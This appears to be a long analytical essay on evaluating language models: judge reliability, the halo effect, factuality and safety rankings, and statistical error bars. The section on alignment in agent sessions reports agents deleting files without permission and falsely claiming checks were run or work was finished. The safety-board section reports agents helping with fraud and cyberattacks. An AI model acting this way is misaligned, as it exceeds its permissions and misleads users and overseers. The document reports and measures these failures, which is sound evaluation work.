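The pilot study for HUMAINE provides some of the best evidence for a single overall score. In it, 514 Americans each used six different models, one for each of six everyday tasks such as planning meals or choosing a gift. They rated each conversation on 30 qualities, including accuracy, tone, flexibility, transparency and cultural awareness.

The ratings overlapped so much that the researchers could not separate most of the qualities. They used factor analysis, which looks for hidden causes behind correlations. Only four factors explained more of the variation than a single average rating would. When the researchers tried five factors, with task effectiveness and reasoning separate, the estimated correlation between those two was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, and an estimate like this usually means that the data don't distinguish the two.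 Trust and safety differed somewhat more from the other qualities, but still rose and fell with general performance.

The correlations in the pilot suggest that most columns in a 30-column profile would repeat one another, but they don't prove that the qualities go together in the models themselves. A good general impression could have raised all of a participant's ratings (the halo effect). The pilot also used ratings of single conversations with only six models, so it can't show whether the qualities would rank 28 models in the same order.

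### Rankings by age

The HUMAINE ranking also depended on who was judging. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The 22 groups had samples of similar size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age had about twice the effect.

A model's rank could differ widely between age groups. Magistral Medium ranked 1st in the US and 2nd in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but 5th and 10th among people aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older participants and ranked first in the older groups in both countries. Older participants also called more ties when choosing an overall winner (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest group). Ties on task performance rose with age from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style hardly changed.

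Separate axes wouldn't solve this problem, because each axis score also averages over all ages. A company whose customers are mostly retired would need results broken down by age, or reweighted to match its customers if there are too few votes for a breakdown.

### Preference and factuality

Users also have trouble judging whether answers are true. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that takes factuality into account. The new scores had only a weak positive correlation with its users' preferences, and Arena described the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated.

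To measure factuality, Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each response into claims, and keeps the objective ones that can be checked on the web. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Declining to make a claim is never worse than a tie, so a model could do well by saying very little. Users would vote for such a model less often, which is one reason for the weak correlation.

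Long answers are probably another. Arena checked more than two million claims and found that 87% of those in its text battles were true. Responses in those battles averaged five claims. If errors were independent, half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim, and so would three quarters of ten-claim answers. A voter may prefer the ten-claim answer because it looks more thorough, and not notice the mistake. Arena compares the average accuracy of the claims, so the longer answer doesn't lose merely for containing more of them, but it does lose if the extra claims are less reliable.

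The pattern differed somewhat by company. As factuality counted for more, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. It had been fifth in Arena's preference ranking that month, according to the copy in *AI Weekly 7 24 Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG. Preference scores have risen over time at nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI had also steadily improved factuality, a difference that the preference ranking alone doesn't show.

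### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Intelligence Index, measures how much a model knows separately from whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that never declines has a rate of 100%, however much it knows.

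Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis's November 2026 article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The company's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. As the titles suggest, both models were at or near the top of the overall index at the time. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. The four models did not all use the same effort setting, which may account for some of the difference.

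Suppose two models each answer 55 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 45, the first answers 59% wrongly, giving 27 wrong answers, and declines the other 18. The second answers 11% wrongly, giving 5 wrong answers, and declines the other 40. They know the same amount, but a user who can't check the answers would be much safer with the second. Someone brainstorming product names might not care. The difference would barely show in the Intelligence Index, which gives little weight to avoiding made-up answers.

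Gemini does better than GPT here, the reverse of Arena's result. Part of the explanation may be that Arena's analysis is from July, before Gemini 4. The two tests also measure different things. Arena measures how many of a model's claims are true in ordinary conversations, most of which are about facts the model has learned. AA-Omniscience measures how a model responds when it hasn't learned the answer. A column labelled "factuality" could report either measure, and the two might rank the same models differently.

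### Alignment in agent sessions

In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used them as agents for real work. It measures failures such as unauthorised actions, false attributions and deceptive claims that work is finished. Arena reported that some agents had deleted files without permission and some had claimed to have run checks they never performed. Users may not discover such failures until later, if at all, so a vote taken straight after the session could miss them.

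GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models on the Alignment Index. The top of the main text leaderboard, which ranks models by preference, was different. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first and GPT-6.1 Sol, at its maximum setting, was outside the top 15. The comparison is rough because the text leaderboard covers chat, while the Alignment Index covers longer tasks.

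Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) is a closer match because it also uses agent sessions. On the same date in November, it ranked Claude Opus 5.5 2nd and GPT-6.1 Sol 13th, with no version of Grok 4.7 in the top 15, all at the models' highest listed settings. So Opus 5.5 did well on both coding and alignment, while the other two ranked among the best only on alignment. Arena also found that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next, which suggests that it rises with general ability, but the coding and alignment rankings differ too much for one to replace the other.

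Within the Coding Index, the separate measures agree fairly well. Twelve of the index's top 15 models were also in the top 15 for task completion, although some agreement is inevitable because task completion is part of the index. The gaps between models changed more than the order. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but was 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion, so most of its lead must come from the other parts of the index: users' praise and complaints, how well the model follows corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line.

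Arena had recently redefined two of those parts, and the changes show how a faulty definition can make an axis look more independent than it is. In September, Arena explained that its steerability score had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit, so the score did not reflect that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections. In October, Arena made a similar change to its command-line score, which had ignored sessions without errors, and many models moved. A reader should check whether a score rewards the right thing before taking an unusual ranking on one axis as evidence of a hidden strength.

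### The agent safety board

Arena published a separate safety ranking for agents on 3 December 2026. ifeng's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models then judged whether the agent had helped.

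On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs, but the range was wide:

| Model | Complied, share of runs |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 8.4% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% |

With 735 requests, these differences are far too large to be noise. They are also evidence against the idea that HUMAINE participants called so many ties on trust because all models had become equally safe, although these models are newer and were tested on a different kind of task.

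This order is hard to predict from Arena's capability rankings. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th of 69 models on the Coding Index in November. Inkling 2 Small was not listed there, but an earlier small model from the same company, Inkling-Small, was 68th. If Inkling 2 Small is also a weak coder, a buyer using the Coding Index would probably overlook it, even though it is the safest model on the board. The board leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it can't yet show whether the leaders of the preference ranking are safe by this measure.

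Over five attempts, the agents' average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose to 28.8%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash's rose to 68.3%. The agents were more willing to help with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), so even a single safety score averages over different weaknesses. In 29.5% of cases, an agent used a tool before eventually refusing. A judge who read only the final message would have counted these cases as refusals and might have ranked the models differently.

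A model could get a perfect 0% compliance rate by refusing every request, but most users also want it to answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published two days before Arena's board, introduced a Safety Index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. Refusing the request for a murder mystery twist would look safe on Arena's board, but the Safety Index is designed to detect such mistakes.

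## Can judges tell the axes apart?

A score labelled "factuality" is useful only if the judge assessed facts. The judge may instead have formed a general impression of the response and let it influence every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike documented it in people's ratings of one another in 1920. If the effect is strong enough, six separate scores are little more than one score repeated six times, with some noise that makes them differ.

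Axis scores can rise and fall together without a halo effect. A strong model may write answers that are more accurate, more thorough and clearer than a weak model's, so even a perfect judge's scores would be correlated.

There are two better tests. One is to change a single quality of a response, keep the rest the same and see which scores change. If making an answer ruder lowers its factuality score, the judge isn't scoring factuality alone. The other is to estimate how good each response is on each axis, usually from many judges' scores, and look at how each judge's scores differ from the estimates. Suppose that, based on the other judges' scores, two essays should each get 3 out of 5 for both grammar and argument. One judge gives the first essay 4 for both and the second essay 2 for both. This judge scored the first essay higher than expected on both axes and the second lower on both,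 which suggests a general liking for the first essay.

A judge can also fail by not reacting when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that tests of judges usually check only that a verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. The FLASK experiment with lengthened answers was a test of this kind, and a judge that gave every answer a 4 would have passed it. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, either changing only the wording or making the claim go further than its evidence, for example by deleting a hedge. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. On average, seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. The judges detected an edit more often when it made a claim cover more situations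 than when it made the claim sound more certain.

### People and confident errors

People have the same trouble with certainty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As an attention check, the study included responses that the same models had written to different prompts. These responses were irrelevant to the prompts shown with them, but they should have contained about as many false statements as the others. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request.

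The workers correctly rated these responses lower for relevance and did not change their ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which the workers decided early on that a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound either cautious or authoritative and hid this instruction from the workers. They also checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The experiment needed this second check because cautious responses also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge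 that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

A different group of workers rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. So an overall score gives factuality too little weight, and adding a separate factuality score from the same kind of worker doesn't fully fix this, because that score partly measures how confident the response sounds.

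### What GPT-4o's scores had in common

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for similar overlaps in the scores of language models. They changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared two responses on five criteria before giving an overall verdict, and told it not to mix the criteria. They then ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and found three factors, which they named quality, accuracy and brevity. The table shows each criterion's loadings, which here are its correlations with the factors.

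| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 93% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 87% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4% |

Correctness, completeness and style all load at about 0.8 on the first factor, so GPT-4o usually preferred the same response on all three. The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style (0.81 × 0.81 + 0.57 × 0.33 − 0.10 × 0.33). But the accuracy factor accounts for about a third of the variation in correctness (the square of its loading, 0.57²), so GPT-4o did sometimes prefer one response for its facts and the other for its style.

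This analysis can't show how much of the overlap comes from a halo effect, because it doesn't remove true differences in quality. The models in the paper's experiments ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Any competent judge would have found the better ones more correct, more complete and better written.

Safety loads on none of the factors, but most models got nearly identical safety scores. A score that hardly varies will be nearly uncorrelated with everything else, whatever it measures. The result is therefore weak evidence for Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that safety is almost entirely independent of the other criteria, and a weak reason to report it separately. Many of Arena-Hard's prompts are about programming, so the judge probably saw little that was relevant to safety, like the HUMAINE participants who called so many ties on trust.

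Feuer and colleagues also took the responses of their top-scoring model and reversed one important fact in each, so that one answer now told the user to make sure that data was *not* normalised. This lowered the model's overall score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Reversing one fact in a long answer is a smaller edit than adding sarcasm throughout, but a user would still be much better off with a rude answer that works. Feuer and colleagues report only the overall score for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether the judge failed to detect the errors or detected them and gave them little weight.

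A follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a judge's overall verdict may have little to do with its scores on separate criteria. The paper tests how well four judges' scores on the five criteria predict their own overall verdicts on Arena-Hard. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. A developer who used the DeepSeek judge's scores to find out why a model had lost would learn almost nothing. The criteria also overlapped even more than in the first paper, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs.

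### Essays and summaries

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is more favorable to the judges. In this study, 12 language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five competencies. Each model's scores on different competencies had an average correlation between 0.48 and 0.79. These averages fell to between 0.15 and 0.49 after Sunkavalli removed the effects of the essay's quality, the competency's difficulty and the judge's general harshness. Much of the apparent halo therefore came from real differences in essay quality, though some of it remained for every judge.

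Sunkavalli had planned to compare these figures with those of trained human raters, who had scored two sets of English essays. The humans' figures were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the models at first seemed to have the stronger halo. But this comparison mixed different essays, rubrics and languages. When the models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, the result reversed:

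| Essay set | Language models, range | Language models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no model had a stronger halo than the worse of the two humans. But the humans' halo figures had risen a lot even though they hadn't rescored any essays, probably because the new calculation estimated each essay's quality from eleven models and only two people. If a person liked an essay more than the models did, that person's scores would be above the estimate on every trait, and the calculation would count this as a halo even if the person was right. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns against comparing halo figures between studies that use different essays or calculations.

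In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether judges separate the criteria at all. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Experts and crowd workers had already rated the same summaries. For each group and model, the researchers measured how closely the scores on any two criteria matched, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low alpha means the rater treats the two criteria as different things.

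The average was 0.45 for the crowd workers, 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. By this measure, the models separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did and much better than the crowd workers did, but in a different way. The experts' coherence scores tended to match their relevance scores (0.52), and their consistency scores tended to match their fluency scores (0.43). Gemma's closest match was between coherence and fluency (0.53), while its consistency and fluency scores disagreed more than they would by chance (−0.42).

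Some of this separation may come from the models scoring some criteria more harshly than others. Alpha falls when one set of scores is lower than the other, even if both put the summaries in the same order. Both models gave high scores for consistency and much lower ones for fluency, so these two criteria would look distinct even if each model ranked the summaries identically on both.

Haldar and colleagues also looked for internal features of the models that tracked the experts' ratings. When they selected features from two separate halves of the data, the selections overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen for the same criterion, but by only 62% and 40% for different criteria. This suggests that the models don't apply one general notion of quality. However, the experts' ratings determined which features were selected, so part of the difference may reflect how the experts separated the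 criteria.

### Reliability on each criterion

A judge that separates the axes may still score some of them badly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with a method that exam designers use to check questions. They made trivial changes to the judge's prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and fitted this formula to the scores:

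P(score is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the true quality of the response, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving k points or more, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones. (This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.) Suppose one response is a unit above the threshold for 4 points and another is a unit below it. If α is 2, the judge gives the better response at least 4 points 88% of the time and the worse one 12% of the time. If α is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a single score is weak evidence of which response is better.

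Choi and colleagues called a judge reliable if at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality was real rather than estimation error. They also required its measurements to stay stable when the prompt changed slightly. Results on both tests differed by criterion, and none of the seven judges was acceptable on every criterion. More detailed wording of the criteria helped. A profile therefore needs a reliability figure for the judge on each axis.

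Safety shows how much can depend on how an axis is defined. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the responses of one chat model and asked six yes-or-no questions about each response. One was whether the response was safe, and the others covered refusal, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. Some user requests involved violence, crime or self-harm. Others were for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

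The judges were more consistent on the violent and criminal requests. On the requests for advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. More votes wouldn't settle this, because the judges disagree about what "safe" means.

The researchers also translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict every time. On the safety of advice, Cohere's Command-A agreed with itself in 98.7% of cases, yet its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. The two figures are compatible because Command-A gave nearly every response the same verdict. A judge that called 99% of responses safe at random would agree with itself 0.99² + 0.01², or 98%, of the time. Raw agreement on a safety axis can therefore be high even when the judge barely distinguishes between responses.

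### Changing the judge or its instructions

If a judge can separate accuracy from general quality, telling it to put accuracy first should change its verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested this on Arena-Hard by using the same responses from two models to 500 prompts and changing only the judging. The usual judge was GPT-4.1. An outcome is a win for either model or a tie, and the overall score runs from 0 to 100.

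| What changed | Overall score moved by | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat run) | About 1 point | 21% |
| Accuracy comes first | 0.5 points | 27% |
| Verdict without reasoning | 4.1 points | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 points | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 points | 35% |

Putting accuracy first had a real but small effect. It changed the outcome on about 7% more prompts than repeat runs did, while the overall score stayed almost the same. The two models may have been as evenly matched on accuracy as on everything else, or GPT-4.1 may have judged much the same thing under both sets of instructions, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The new instructions also no longer required the judge to write its own answer first, which could have made it worse at spotting errors.

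Switching to Gemini changed far more outcomes but hardly moved the score, because the changes in each direction cancelled out. The two judges are therefore not interchangeable for someone using individual verdicts to find a model's weaknesses, though they would seem so to an evaluator who looked only at the total.

When the judge was asked for a verdict without reasoning, the main change was that ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. This setup also removed several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Even so, a high tie rate on an axis could reflect the judge's instructions as much as the similarity of the models.

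Absolute ratings depend on the judge even more. In Sunkavalli's audit, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. This makes it even riskier to combine scores from different judges, as just-eval-instruct does when it averages safety with the other axes.

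### Scoring one criterion per call

The usual remedy for a halo is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call. When a language model gives five scores in one reply, it produces each score with the earlier ones already in its context, so a harsh first score can lower the rest. Separate calls prevent this. The 800 ordinary requests in just-eval-instruct would then take 4,000 calls per model instead of 800, although Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the cost rises much less than the number of calls.

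Sunkavalli provides the best evidence that scoring one axis at a time weakens the halo. Six of the cheaper judges rescored the same Brazilian essays one competency at a time. The halo weakened for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But a weaker halo doesn't mean that the scores are more accurate, since a judge that scored every competency at random would have no halo.

Other results suggest that the practical benefit is limited. Feuer and colleagues (2025) found that scoring the criteria separately changed the scores a lot but not the models' ranking. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language models both ways on about 5,000 human-labeled verdicts and reached the same main conclusions each time. FLASK's gain in agreement with people doesn't settle the matter, because it came from comparing ratings of separate skills with one overall rating.

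Rao and Callison-Burch also found that on criteria with more than two levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A program that gave constant ratings without reading the replies matched the human label exactly 60% of the time, while the three language-model judges did so 39% to 55% of the time. Exact matching is a strict standard, since a judge that always rated one point too low would never match but would still rank the replies correctly. But because the judges share errors, adding more of them won't necessarily help, and their agreement is weak evidence that an axis measures what its name suggests.

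Separate calls also can't correct a mistake that the response itself causes. If a confident tone makes a false statement look true, it will probably still do so when the judge scores only factuality. Separate calls are worth making when someone will act on the individual scores, but they make little difference to a ranking.

### Which axes a judge can score

Judges are most reliable on qualities they can point to in the text. Hosking's crowd workers agreed much more about whether a response was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than about whether it was factual (0.64). On violent and criminal requests, all six of Vishnubhotla's judges were consistent about refusals across languages, with alphas of 0.86 to 0.99. On requests for advice, they were most consistent about whether the response explained itself and whether it gave warnings. Cultural sensitivity was the least reliable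 criterion, so an evaluator who needs to score it should probably ask people from the cultures concerned.

For qualities that need more interpretation, the news summaries can be used to compare models' ratings directly with experts' ratings. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts' median rating and the average agreement of one expert with the other two.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Expert |
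|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

The models did about as well as an expert on relevance and nearly as well on coherence, though matching the median of three experts is slightly easier than matching the median of two. They did very poorly on fluency, but this may be because the summaries were all in lower case, the rubric penalised formatting problems, and the experts had given 86% of the summaries full marks. Before rounding, the models' fluency scores had a modest positive correlation with the experts'. An evaluator could find and correct this kind of error by first comparing the judge's scores with people's on a small sample.

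Depth and completeness are harder to judge separately from style, because judges often prefer the same response for both its thoroughness and its style. Checklists like HealthBench's are one way to address this. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the three language models matched the human verdict on 70% to 80% of HealthBench's criteria. That agreement is high enough for a developer to see roughly where a model falls short, but not to trust every mark.

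Safety needs its own prompts, as the HUMAINE ties suggested, and a definition that settles cases such as financial advice before judging starts.

Factuality is the axis that most needs another method, since both people and language models overlook confidently stated errors. The judge needs something to check the response against. In the news summaries, it had the article and agreed fairly well with the experts about consistency. Reference answers also helped GPT-4 mark maths problems. Open conversation usually has neither a source article nor a reference answer, so an evaluator has to look up each claim, as Arena does for its factuality ranking. This takes more work than asking for a rating from 1 to 5, and it covers only claims for which a source exists.

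## How much a breakdown can show with few prompts

Ten medical prompts can't establish how good a model is at medicine, even if the judge never makes a mistake, because another ten might have produced quite a different score. A breakdown divides one set of prompts among many scores, so each score is less certain than the overall one.

### The standard error of a slice

The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the score the model would get if tested on every prompt of the same kind. Miller (2024) derives it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population.

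Suppose a model's scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of σ, so their variance is σ². The variances of independent scores add up, which gives the sum of n scores a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

SE = σ / √n

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

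If a category contains one eighth of the prompts, its score has a standard error √8, or about 2.8, times that of the overall score. MT-Bench has ten prompts in each of eight categories. If ratings on its 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, the score on all 80 prompts has a standard error of 0.22 and an interval of plus or minus 0.44. A category score has a standard error of 0.63 and an interval of plus or minus 1.24, so a model that scores 8 on writing and 7 on roleplay may be equally good at both.

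The factor of 2.8 holds if scores vary as much within the slice as across the whole test. Prompts on one narrow topic are often more alike, which makes the error somewhat smaller.

The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, and related questions break this assumption. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The two turns of a conversation also form a cluster, so 20 ratings from ten conversations may contain little more information than ten ratings.

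### Three sources of noise

If an evaluator repeats a test with new prompts, the score can change for three reasons. The new prompts may be easier, the model may happen to give better answers (it normally chooses its words partly at random), and the judge may happen to be more generous. Call the variances from these sources P, A and J. If the model answers each of n prompts K times and the judge rates each answer R times, then:

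Variance of the mean = (P + A/K + J/(K × R)) / n

Only adding prompts reduces all three parts of the variance. New answers to the same prompts reduce A and J, while new ratings of the same answers reduce only J. The table below uses invented values of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, which add up to the variance of 4 in the example above.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Ratings per answer | Total ratings | Standard error |
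|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.32 |

With ten prompts, even unlimited answers and ratings would only bring the standard error down to 0.49.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same calculation for AI agents. If tasks differ five times as much as repeated runs of the same task, 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Repeated runs are still useful when there are no more tasks to add, or when the evaluator wants to know how consistent an agent is. On the hardest level of GAIA, which has only 26 questions, about 70% of the variation in the scores of GPT-4o with web search came from differences between runs of the same question.

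Repeated runs can also make the score on a small slice look far more precise than it is. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks 40 times each and succeeds in 70% of the 400 runs. Treating all 400 as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs of the same task, the correct figure is about 13 points. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that wrongly treats runs as independent, although they warn against pooling runs elsewhere in the paper. The simplest remedy is to average each task's runs and then calculate the standard error from the ten averages.

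Whether the choice of prompts counts as noise depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. If a clinic only needs a model to answer a fixed list of ten questions, the choice of prompts adds no noise, and repeated runs can measure performance on that list as precisely as the clinic likes. Most readers of a "medical" score want to know how the model will do on other medical questions, so they have to count the choice of prompts as noise. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not when it accounted for the choice of questions.

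Some evaluators try to avoid random variation between answers by making the model always choose its most likely next word, as just-eval-instruct does. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model with that setting. A model that would otherwise answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong. This turns random variation between answers into a fixed difference between questions, which repeated runs can't average out.

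### Noise from the judge

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when it compares the same two responses repeatedly. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. These figures are probably higher than a typical evaluator would see today, because both judges are old and the responses were closely matched. Yagubyan also sorted the 29 pairs into ten categories. The judges seemed much less consistent in some categories than in others, but each category had only two to four pairs, too few to establish that the differences were real.

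More verdicts from one judge don't help if that judge consistently favours a particular model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the size of this problem from about 350,000 ratings, in which nine judges scored responses from 42 model configurations from 0 to 5. The error variance of the difference between two models has one part that shrinks with more prompts and another, due to judges' preferences for particular models, that shrinks only with more judges.

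With one judge and 30 prompts from MT-Bench, two models had to differ by 0.63 points for the gap to be significant. With 80 prompts, they still had to differ by 0.54. These two results imply that the gap would have to be roughly 0.85 in a ten-prompt category, and a little under 0.5 even with unlimited prompts. Anand then looked up 17 MT-Bench improvements reported in papers. After conversion to the same scale, the median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were too small to be significant.

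Those thresholds may be too strict for a careful evaluator. Three of the nine judges were weak, outdated or duplicates, and agreement about the models improved considerably when Anand left them out. Agreement was higher still with pairwise comparison, where four judges compared responses with those of a fixed opponent and hardly disagreed about which models were best. But with only 30 prompts, two models' win rates still had to differ by 19 percentage points to be told apart, even when the judges saw each pair in both orders.

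Judges matter even more when the reader cares about the level of a score, because one judge may be harsher than another towards every model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges assess 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, including disagreements over particular responses and different reactions to the wording of their instructions. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding prompts makes a confidence interval based on those standard errors less trustworthy, because the interval narrows while the judge's bias stays the same.

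On MMLU, by contrast, where an answer key replaces the judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. An evaluator can learn which kind of noise dominates by running a small pilot with several judges and several versions of the instructions. In the safety test, using three judges and three versions would cut the standard error roughly in half for nine times the cost. Repeating everything many times as well would cost 120 times as much as the original test and reduce the error little further.

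Anyone measuring a judge's consistency should check that repeated requests actually reach the judge. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of them returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### A ten-prompt category

If a model passes seven of the ten prompts in a category, its pass rate p is 0.7. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail scores is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14.5 percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 98%, so the model might fail most prompts of this kind or almost none of them.

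This interval is also flawed because it estimates the noise from the same few results as the score. If the model passes all ten prompts, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though a model with a true pass rate of 80% would pass all ten about 11% of the time.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by testing every possible true pass rate. It keeps each rate p for which the observed rate, p̂, is close enough:

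|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The noise term on the right now depends on the rate being tested. When a model passes all ten prompts, the lowest rate that qualifies is 72%. The standard error at that rate is about 14 points, and 1.96 times this is 28 points, which is the gap between 72% and the observed 100%.

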